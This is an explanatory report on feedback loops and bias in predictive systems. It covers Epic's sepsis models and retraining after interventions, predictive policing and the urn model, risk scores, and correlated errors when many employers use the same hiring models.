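Epic released a new model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) published the largest test so far in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and ran the old model silently alongside the new one.

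| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Correct alerts, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new model was better than the original at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy (an AUC of 80% to 90%) when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it corrects the original's worst fault.

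The model still produces mostly false alarms. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The model also gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases.

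The results also depend on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge such models once per patient, and the figures in the table count each hospital visit once. When Wong and colleagues judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the new model's AUC was 75% to 86%, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. The per-visit figures suit a hospital that keeps a watchlist, but a nurse deciding whether to see a patient immediately needs the four-hour figures.

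In August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. TechTarget reported that Epic responded to the 2026 meta-analysis by saying that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that independent researchers had validated the current one. Both points are fair, but neither helps patients in hospitals that haven't switched.

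Even the improved target depends partly on what doctors did. The clinical definition counts a case only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is counted as not having it. Wong and colleagues checked whether the model worked worse for any racial group and found no major difference beyond what each group's sepsis rate would predict. But if doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, this check would not detect it.

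An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then count as evidence that the alert was right. The researchers think this effect was small, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model and recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

### When a useful tool spoils its own data

Several years ago, researchers identified another problem with retraining on local records. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a warning sign and 1,000 do not. A model flags everyone with the sign, and doctors treat them, preventing 80% of the expected collapses.

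| | Collapses before the model | Collapses once doctors act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 300 (30%) | 60 (6%) |
| No warning sign | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

The model has prevented 240 collapses. But a new model fitted to the second column would give the sign little weight. If the hospital installs it, doctors will stop treating patients with the sign early, and the 300 collapses will return. If the treatment worked 90% of the time, only 30 patients with the sign would collapse, and the new model would associate the sign with good health. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) named this mistake "naive model replacement".

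Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used 130,000 intensive care admissions at two hospital groups to simulate what happens when doctors act on a model's warnings of death and the model is then retrained. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly does not flag, after one retraining. It therefore raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths.

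One tool can also distort another's data. When the hospital first used a model to predict kidney injury and then built one to predict death, the second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. Two models running at once reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These losses depend on how often doctors follow the advice and how well the treatment works. The researchers had to assume values for both, and hospitals seldom know them.

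Monitoring a model's accuracy can therefore mislead a hospital. In the example above, the original model's forecasts start to look wrong because the treatment works. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that the reverse can also happen. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have helped, the patients do badly and the model appears accurate.

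### What hospitals can do about it

Leaving a model alone is not safe either, because patients and practices change. One hospital had to switch off its sepsis alerts temporarily during the first wave of COVID-19, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) used records from 2018 to 2023 to test a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Retraining every six months raised the model's average AUC from 87.5% to 89.3%, and retraining every three months did no better. Because the test used past records, no doctor had acted on the model's forecasts, so the forecasts could not have affected the data.

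Keeping the old data is a partial remedy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to maintain medical models, describes an experiment in which repeated updates could increase false positives while the AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history held up better than updating with recent patients only. The old data helps in the example above because pooling both columns gives a collapse rate of 18% for patients with the sign and 5% for the others. The new model therefore still treats the sign as a warning, though a weaker one than it should be. This protection fades as treated patients come to outnumber the earlier ones.

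Vaid and his co-authors recommend recording which patients a prediction affected, so that later developers can account for the effect. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses a more direct method, in which doctors treat some patients without seeing a score. Their outcomes show what happens under ordinary care, but if the score improves care, those patients are worse off without it.

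None of these remedies is standard practice. Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and that there is no standard solution for models that drift once doctors respond to them. Their own study would have been cleaner if both versions had run for a while without sending alerts to the wards, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

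## Predictive policing: when decisions produce the data for the next decisions

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Police patrol the forecast locations and record the crimes they find there, and those records train the next forecast. The hospital models in the previous section could make a real danger look smaller, because doctors treated the patients the models flagged. Patrols can have the opposite effect and make an ordinary district look dangerous.

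R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* divides the software into place-based systems, which forecast locations, and person-based systems, which forecast individuals. Researchers have studied one place-based product, PredPol, more closely than any other. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it and released it in 2011. Its mathematics comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. For each square on a city map, PredPol calculates

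expected crime rate = μ + Σ θωe^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's usual rate, the sum runs over the past crimes recorded in the square, and t is the time since each one. Each recorded crime raises the forecast immediately, and the effect then fades at a speed that depends on ω. In total, each record adds θ expected crimes. The formula has no term for how often police were present in the square. PredPol therefore predicts where crimes will be recorded, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, and this may not be where most crimes happen.

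### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested how PredPol's published formula would handle drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they built a computer-generated population that matched Oakland's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square used drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

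They then ran the formula on the police records to choose targets for each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. The software reproduced a pattern already in the records, with no feedback involved.

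To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the software sent a patrol and used the extra records in later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for the rest of the city kept growing. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% figure rather than measuring how much more crime officers find when they look.

Critics of the study objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, although The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, later counted nearly 9,600 PredPol forecasts of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police, and that any software using uncorrected police records would have the same problem. Lum defends the principle, but drug crime is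 close to a worst case because police usually learn of drug possession by looking for it, whereas victims report burglaries and car thefts themselves.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve exactly. A police force has one patrol and two districts, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day follows the same steps:

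1. The force draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the district of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. The patrol finds a crime with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If it finds one, the force adds another ball of the same colour. If it finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

The model's assumptions favor the police, because its officers have no prejudice and find crime at the true rate wherever they go. The problem is that a district can add a ball only when officers visit it.

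Suppose first that the two districts have the same crime rate. A fair system would eventually send half of the patrols to each. In the urn, the split does settle down, but at a value that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. Ensign and colleagues use a known result: if the urn starts with a balls of one colour and b of the other, the final share is a random draw from the Beta(a, b) distribution. For some starting positions, this implies:

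| Starting records, district A and district B | Average final share of patrols for A | Range that covers 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 5–95% |
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 32–68% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 42–58% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 52–68% |

If each district starts with one ball, every split of the patrols is equally likely, and there is an even chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of them. With a longer history, the split depends less on chance. But if past policing gave district A 60 of the 100 records, A gets 60% of the patrols on average, however long the process runs, so the loop neither enlarges nor corrects the original bias.

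Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate eventually receives all the patrols. If A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%, B should get about 52% of the patrols in proportion to its crime, but its share approaches 100%. This happens because patrols in B produce more crime records on average, and each record brings B more patrols.

The proof covers only the limit, so it is worth checking how long this would take. Let a and b be the numbers of balls. On an average day, A gains 0.10 × a/(a+b) balls and B gains 0.11 × b/(a+b). In proportion to its own size, B's pile therefore always grows 1.1 times as fast as A's. It follows that b grows as the 1.1 power of a, and the ratio b/a grows as the 0.1 power of a. Starting from equal piles:

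| Growth in A's records | Ratio of B's records to A's | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.26 | 56% |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 80% |
| 3.5 billion times | 9.0 | 90% |

If each district started with 500 records and the force sent out 100 patrols a day, B would take about 385 years to reach a two-thirds share. So although runaway is certain given unlimited time, it can happen far too slowly to matter.

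Discarding old records, as real systems do, makes this loop much faster. When old records are kept, they slow the loop because each new record makes less difference as the total grows. Ensign and colleagues model the discarding by giving every ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The urn then stops growing and replaces its contents about every 100 days, and B's lead over A increases by roughly 10% in that time. B reaches two-thirds of the patrols in about two years instead of 385. An agency therefore makes this loop more dangerous if it trains only on recent data, although doing so is usually a sensible way to keep up with change.

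Their simulations with Oakland figures used this kind of forgetting and larger differences between districts. The district with the most past drug incidents had an estimated 3.69 a day and the district with the second most had 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose towards 100%. The researchers report similar results without forgetting, though the power rule implies a slower increase.

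### Crimes that residents report

Residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports keep adding balls for a district the police have stopped visiting. Ensign and colleagues extend the model to include them and conclude that reports weaken the loop without removing it. Their formula for the final split shows how strong the effect is. For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, it gives:

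| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Final share of patrols for the 11% district |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (the correct share) |

Even a small proportion of independent reports prevents the extreme result. In the Oakland example, giving reports half the weight lowers the busiest district's share from 100% to about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. The risk of runaway feedback in a real system therefore depends heavily on which crimes it forecasts, and is much lower if the system learns from burglary reports than if it learns from drug arrests.

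The calculation assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, which they don't. US victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and an earlier government study found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. Such differences bias the forecast even without a feedback loop.

### Discounting what patrols find

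Ensign and colleagues propose keeping a smaller share of the crimes that police find in places they patrol more often. Suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either of two districts, and that district A receives 900 patrols while district B receives 100. The patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, which makes A look nine times as dangerous. The correction discards a share of each district's finds equal to its share of patrols, so it drops 90% of A's and 10% of B's. Nine records remain from each, and the districts correctly look equally dangerous. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction.

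The method changes the data before they enter the software, so a police force could apply it without access to the supplier's code. In simulations of PredPol, which trained on the previous 180 days, the uncorrected forecasts swung widely and did not settle at the true ratio. The corrected forecasts varied around the true ratio but were still noisy. One reason may be that the method discards data, including 82 of 100 records in the example above. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol rate would serve the same purpose without discarding any.

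The correction removes only the bias that comes from how often police visit a district. If officers also record more offences per visit in one district, because they stop more people there or let fewer off with a warning, that bias remains. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime doesn't reflect actual crime.

### Loops that run in different directions

The urn also assumes that patrols have no effect on crime itself, while police send them out largely to deter it. If a patrol prevents a burglary, the district has one record fewer and its next forecast falls, so this part of the loop sends police elsewhere. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, treats the classification of feedback loops as a way to explain how bias grows over time. One simple way to sort them is by what the decision changes:

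| What the decision changes | Example | Effect on the next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Which events get recorded | A patrol finds drugs where it was sent | Risk looks too high where police go |
| The events themselves | A patrol deters a burglary, or a doctor prevents a collapse | Risk looks lower than it would be without the intervention |
| A person's own record | An arrest raises a later bail score | The person looks riskier at the next decision |

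One system can contain several of these loops. A later section covers a related problem in language models trained on text that other models wrote.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol in their spare time. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or from the department's own crime analysts, and the officers did not know which. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and 3.5% on the analysts' days, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

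*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on analyst days and algorithm days. Across the three divisions, the ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly (p = 0.70). In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Total arrests were not significantly higher on algorithm days in any division.

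But arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 to 326 after an adjustment for unequal numbers of days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime stayed level in two divisions and fell in the third. But that comparison would understate the problem if the extra patrols had added to the crime records.

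The trial is good evidence that replacing analysts with this algorithm caused no large, immediate change in who was arrested. It says much less about feedback:

- Only about 6% of arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so a shift there would hardly affect the division's totals. Within the boxes, the Black share of arrests was 49% on analyst days and 56% on algorithm days. Chance could explain the gap, but the numbers are too small to rule out a real one.
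- Both kinds of day occurred in the same divisions and added to the same crime records. If a loop had built up, it could have affected the analysts' maps as well as the algorithm's.
- No division took part for more than 239 days, and the urn model suggests that runaway can take years.
- The comparison was with human analysts, who may have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues say their study cannot show whether arrests were biased in the first place.

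They also warn that the result may not hold for software that learns from arrests or from crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. Lum and Isaac simulated that situation, so the two studies are compatible. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders conducted the Los Angeles study, so the company had an interest in the result.

### What the deployed software did

The Markup and Gizmodo obtained millions of PredPol crime forecasts that the company had left on an unprotected server. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In 32 of the 38, the neighbourhoods with the most forecasts had a larger Black or Latino share of residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast an assault 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, four of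 them for assault or domestic violence.

PredPol replied that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced duplicate forecasts, and that the software sent more patrols to places where residents reported more crime. The second claim could be true, but the forecasts alone are not enough to confirm or refute it. The company already had reason to investigate the disparity, because a 2018 study led by one of its founders had estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would send two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents as to white ones. The study proposed a version that narrowed the gap but was somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

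Forecasts create a feedback loop only if officers act on them, and the evidence that they do is weak. The Markup found no strong link between forecasts and arrests in the 11 places that supplied arrest data. Los Angeles officers spent less than a minute at most of the forecast locations, according to the police commission's inspector general. In Plainfield, New Jersey, patrol cars entered only 129 of 23,760 forecast boxes, and the police said that even those visits were coincidences. For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup asked the other 37 departments whether any arrest had resulted directly from a forecast, and none could name one.

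The Plainfield forecasts were also rarely right. Fewer than 100 of 23,631 matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the shift. The software made about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day, so even a perfect forecaster would have been wrong most of the time. The low hit rate helps explain why officers ignored the forecasts, but it does not prove that the forecasts were worse than chance, because few city blocks have a burglary on any given shift.

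No study has shown a runaway feedback loop in a deployed PredPol system. Most departments could not have detected one either, because almost none would or could supply records of when officers followed a forecast. Without those records, a department can't tell whether it finds crime in a place because crime is common there or because its officers keep going back.

Person-based systems can influence their own future data more directly, because the police act on a named individual. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, sent deputies more than 12,500 times to check on people its system had flagged as likely to commit crimes. Each visit gave deputies another chance to record an offence. At least one in ten of those listed were minors, many with only one or two previous arrests.

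### From an arrest to a risk score

American courts and parole boards use risk scores that count previous arrests or convictions, so heavier policing of a district can affect how the justice system later treats its residents, as well as where police patrol next. Suppose two groups break the law equally often, but the police patrol one group's district twice as heavily. Each person there has a 20% chance of arrest in a year, compared with 10% in the other district, and nobody is arrested more than once a year.

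| After five years | Lightly patrolled district | Heavily patrolled district |
|---|---|---|
| At least one arrest | 41% | 67% |
| At least two arrests | 8% | 26% |

Doubling the patrols more than triples the share of people with two or more arrests. If a score classes people with two or more arrests as high risk, it will flag more than three times as many people in the more heavily patrolled district as in the other, even though behaviour is the same in both.

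Checking the score against later events would not reveal the mistake, because the usual test is whether a person is arrested again, and people in the heavily patrolled district are more likely to be. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) makes this objection to COMPAS, a widely used score that predicts reoffending. Rearrest is a proxy for crime, just as cost was a proxy for illness in the hospital score. ProPublica had found in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be classified as higher risk. Critics answered that Black defendants had more prior arrests, which predict rearrest. That defence is sound only if arrests measure offending equally well in both groups.

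Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also find that common statistical models, which they take to include COMPAS, increase the racial bias already in the data. If they are right, a system trained on the consequences of such scores would start each round with more biased data.

One risk score can also affect later ones. O'Brien (2021), in *Compounding Injustice*, counts at least half a dozen decisions, from bail to parole, that algorithms make or influence for a person who goes through the whole process. A high score at the bail hearing makes detention more likely, and detained defendants are under pressure to plead guilty. The conviction then raises the scores used in sentencing, in assigning a prison security level and in any later case. When several scores count the same doubtful arrest, they share the same error, so their agreement adds no evidence.

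Terrence Wilkerson's case shows how this can happen. In 2000, when he was 19, police in New York arrested him for a robbery he did not commit. The court judged him likely to miss his trial and set bail that he couldn't pay. After ten months in jail he accepted a plea deal and went to state prison for two years. Police wrongly arrested him for another robbery 17 years later, and this time an algorithm assessed him, taking the old conviction into account. The court set bail at $25,000. A judge who noticed that the evidence was weak reduced the bail to $2,500. Wilkerson was then free to work with his lawyers, and he was acquitted.

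O'Brien concedes that empirical research on the whole chain is lacking, and he leaves predictive policing out of his analysis. Each link is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of an initial error remains at the end. Wilkerson's second case also shows that a person with time to look at the evidence can break the chain.

### What is still in use

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product from SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code, but Momi, in a review of the field, describes ResourceRouter as location-based predictive policing software that remains in use. Years of criticism and officers' lack of interest seem to have ended PredPol. No police force is known to have stopped using predictive policing because it discovered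 a feedback loop.

The term "predictive policing" has fallen out of favor more than the practice has. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson observed that police now prefer the term "data-driven policing". *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026) reports that the software company Palantir has sold police the latest version of its Gotham platform with assurances that it can pinpoint potential crime locations. In Britain, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the campaign group Liberty, says that police use algorithms to predict both where crime will occur and who will commit it. COMPAS and similar risk scores remain common in American courts.

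*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes US Border Patrol software that searches licence plate records for driving patterns it classes as suspicious and flags the vehicles for officers to stop. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted a 404 Media investigation, which found that the agency's predictive units also analyse people's financial activity. These units pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the outcomes of these stops train later versions of the software, it will have data only on the drivers it flagged. Residents' reports, which restrain the loop in the urn model, will not help, because nobody reports innocent drivers who were not stopped. The section on human review describes a European Union rule against such loops in some high-risk systems.

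## Hiring: many stages, many employers, the same model

An applicant usually goes through several rounds at one employer and applies to several employers. A small error in judging that person can repeat from round to round, and from employer to employer if they all use the same software. Evidence about rounds comes mostly from simulations in which the judges could be people or software. Evidence about shared software comes from economic theory and tests of language models, which some employers now use to read CVs.

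### A small bias on the way to the top

In 1996 Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich simulated promotions in a company with eight levels, from 500 jobs at the bottom to 10 at the top. The company began with equal numbers of men and women. Everyone drew a performance score from the same bell curve, and men then received a small bonus to their scores. People left at random, and the highest scorers from the level below took their places. By the time the original workforce had all left, men held 65% of the top jobs.

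The bonus was larger than many retellings suggest. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women of colour in universities, describes it as a 1% downgrade of women's evaluations. In the simulation, sex explained 1% of the variation in scores, which is a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the average man and the average woman. With that gap, the average man scores higher than 58% of the women.

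*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) repeated the simulation and found that its result depends on several assumptions. The disparity takes decades of ordinary promotion rounds to build up. It also requires the bonus to stay the same in every round, men's and women's scores to be equally spread out, and people to leave at random at a low, constant rate. The effect shrinks if leaving depends more on performance. A difference in the spread of the two groups' scores can also matter more than a difference in their averages. The paper concludes that developing and recognising talented people might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in ratings, though this advice also rests on a simulation.

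*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), a larger version involving two of the original researchers, modelled companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Women did better in the smaller companies, which had fewer levels and so fewer contests between the bottom and the top. Even when bias explained 5% of the variation in scores, women's share of the upper levels stayed above the researchers' target of 17%. Other obstacles had larger effects. Dividing jobs into line posts, which run the main business, and staff posts, which support it, cut the share of female chief executives to between 25% and 30% without any bias in ratings. Adding the 5% bias lowered that share to 5% in the largest companies and 10% in the smallest.

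### Why multiplying the stages overstates the gap

The earlier five-gate example assumed the same pass ratio at each gate. In practice, the gap in pass rates tends to narrow at later gates. Members of the disfavoured group have to be better qualified to pass, so those who get through are stronger on average than the other candidates who do, and this partly offsets the bias they face later.

Arbuzov gives a formula for the difference. Suppose bias puts two equally able groups 10 points apart, and 80% of the variation in unbiased scores reflects real quality while the rest is noise. Among candidates who only just pass, those from the disfavoured group are 8 points better on average. The difference is less than 10 points because the disfavoured group started further below the bar, so more of its candidates needed luck to reach it. If only half of the variation reflected quality, the difference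 would be 5 points.

The difference in success rates between the two admitted groups can be large when a job is hard to do well and few applicants get in. In one of Arbuzov's simulations, a typical applicant has a 5% chance of succeeding, the gate admits the top 10%, and the bias is strong. The favoured group makes up 92% of those admitted. Its admitted members succeed 17.7% of the time, compared with 34.1% for those admitted from the other group.

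An employer can check for bias by comparing the performance of the women and men it hired, a test the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957. If the women consistently outperform the men, the employer may have held women to a higher standard. The test uses only data on people who were hired, so it avoids the problem of selective labels, which is that nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. But it can mislead when the groups differ in average quality, and it fails if the performance ratings have the same bias as the hiring decisions.

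Arbuzov also follows a bias through six gates that each pass half of the remaining candidates. The favoured group gets a bonus of about 0.17 standard deviations of the scores, close to the one in Martell's simulation. The two groups start with equal numbers, and the last column shows what simple multiplication would predict from the first gate:

| After gate | Favoured candidates left per 100 others | Prediction from multiplying |
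|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 125 | 132 |
| 3 | 134 | 152 |
| 4 | 144 | 175 |
| 5 | 151 | 201 |
| 6 | 156 | 231 |

The favoured group ends with 61% of the places, not the 70% that multiplication would give. The bias still compounds, but less at each successive gate. The gap in pass rates is 6.8 percentage points at the first gate and only 1.6 at the sixth, although every gate is equally biased. An auditor who examined only the final interviews could easily conclude that the employer was nearly fair.

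The remaining candidates also become harder to tell apart, because earlier stages have removed most of the weak ones. In another of Arbuzov's calculations, the correlation between two reviewers' scores falls from 0.34 to 0.27 once an equally reliable review has cut the pool to its top tenth. The reviewers' random errors are no larger than before, but they now affect the outcome more.

### Interviewers who lean the same way

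Employers often add interviewers to make hiring fairer, but this helps less when the interviewers share a bias, as the shared-error formula implies. Arbuzov simulates employers with three interviewers each, where 35% of applicants belong to a group that is as able as everyone else. Some interviewers favour the group and others are biased against it. The group's share of hires varies between employers with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when the three interviewers' biases are independent, and about 18 points when they share a bias.

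This variation is about the same whether the interviewers average their scores or each have a veto. Averaging raises the hires' chance of success by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, but it takes three interviews per applicant instead of about 1.5.

If every interviewer at every employer is biased towards the group by the same amount, the group receives 57% of all jobs. If each interviewer's bias is just as strong but in a random direction, the group receives about 37%, close to its share of applicants. The opposing biases still treat individuals unfairly, but they nearly cancel across the market. When one model replaces many recruiters, there are no opposing biases to cancel its own.

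Giving one executive the final decision is a trade-off. If the earlier panels' members have biases that are independent of one another, a group's chances vary more from firm to firm with an executive (13.9 points) than with a fresh panel of eight (8.4 points). If the members think much alike, the executive reduces the variation slightly, from 17.5 points to 15.0, but only because one person's judgment is noisier than a panel's. The hires' success rate also falls, from 85.9% to 83.9%. Choosing panel members with different biases works better than either an executive or a fresh panel.

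These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate what happens at real employers, because the model's bias terms do not come from a real panel and its interviewers cannot confer, learn or respond to incentives. Arbuzov compared the magnitudes with real data in one case, an AI conference where two committees judged the same papers. In 2014, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted, and the model gives 48.1%. But that calculation uses the measured correlation between the committees' scores and no bias term, so it doesn't test the results about bias.

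### One ranking for every employer

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many institutions on the same or very similar models. The usual worry is that one hidden fault could affect all of them at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can make hiring worse even when nothing unusual goes wrong and the shared model is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

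In one model, two firms each have one job to fill. They choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. Recruiters at the two firms make independent errors, but the software gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt, even though both would be better off if they had kept their recruiters.

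A small example shows why. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to any employer. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the software does so 59.8% of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the software.) The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

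| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| This firm uses the software | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm gains by using the software, whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and their hires are worth 123.6 on average instead of 124.1. The firm that chooses first benefits from the better ranking, and the average value of its hire rises from 142.9 to 147.2. But the firm that chooses second must now take the software's second choice instead of using an independent ranking, and the average value of its hire falls from 105.4 to 100.

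The loss is about 0.5%, and it occurs only within a narrow range of software accuracy. If the software found the best candidate more than about 60.5% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. Below about 59.3%, a firm whose rival used the software would do better to keep its recruiter. These limits would change with the number of jobs and candidates.

Later theoretical work also suggests that sharing a model usually does employers only modest harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that having the option to share a model can do only modest harm if firms choose rationally whether to use it. It also considers a shared score that averages every firm's own estimate of each candidate, so that all the firms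 use the same ranking but it includes the information from their separate judgments. The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model therefore comes from discarding independent opinions, which a shared ranking need not do.

If firms that use a common score all interview the same top scorers, they compete for a few people and waste interviews. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically when firms account for their rivals' choices. These results concern total welfare, however, and a market can fill its jobs well even if every firm rejects the same people.

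### One applicant, ten employers

Suppose that 10,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and that each employer's screen wrongly rejects half of them. Arbuzov's formula for rejection by every firm gives these results:

| Errors at the ten employers | Wrongly rejected by all ten | Average number of screens passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 5 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 909 | 5 |
| Identical | 5,000 | 5 |

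Each employer has the same error rate in all three rows, so none could discover the difference by checking its own decisions. To find it, a regulator would have to follow the same applicants across employers. Applying again may help a person rejected because of noise, but not one rejected because of a lasting bias.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in 2022 that training models on shared data made them more likely to fail the same individuals. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues used 11 datasets to examine commercial systems that process text, images and speech, and generally found that some people were misjudged by every available system. When a system improved, the change mostly helped people whom another system already judged correctly. None of these datasets recorded real hiring decisions.

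*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) first compared models' answers on multiple-choice tests. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them. An employer that changes supplier may therefore get almost the same judgments.

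The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and compared some of the ratings with their own. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, which makes all 20 models together equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a mistaken human rating would make all the models appear to err together.

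In a simulated job market, 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have received none, since every firm would have interviewed the same people. Some of those excluded were probably unsuitable, so the 20% is not a rate of unfair rejection.

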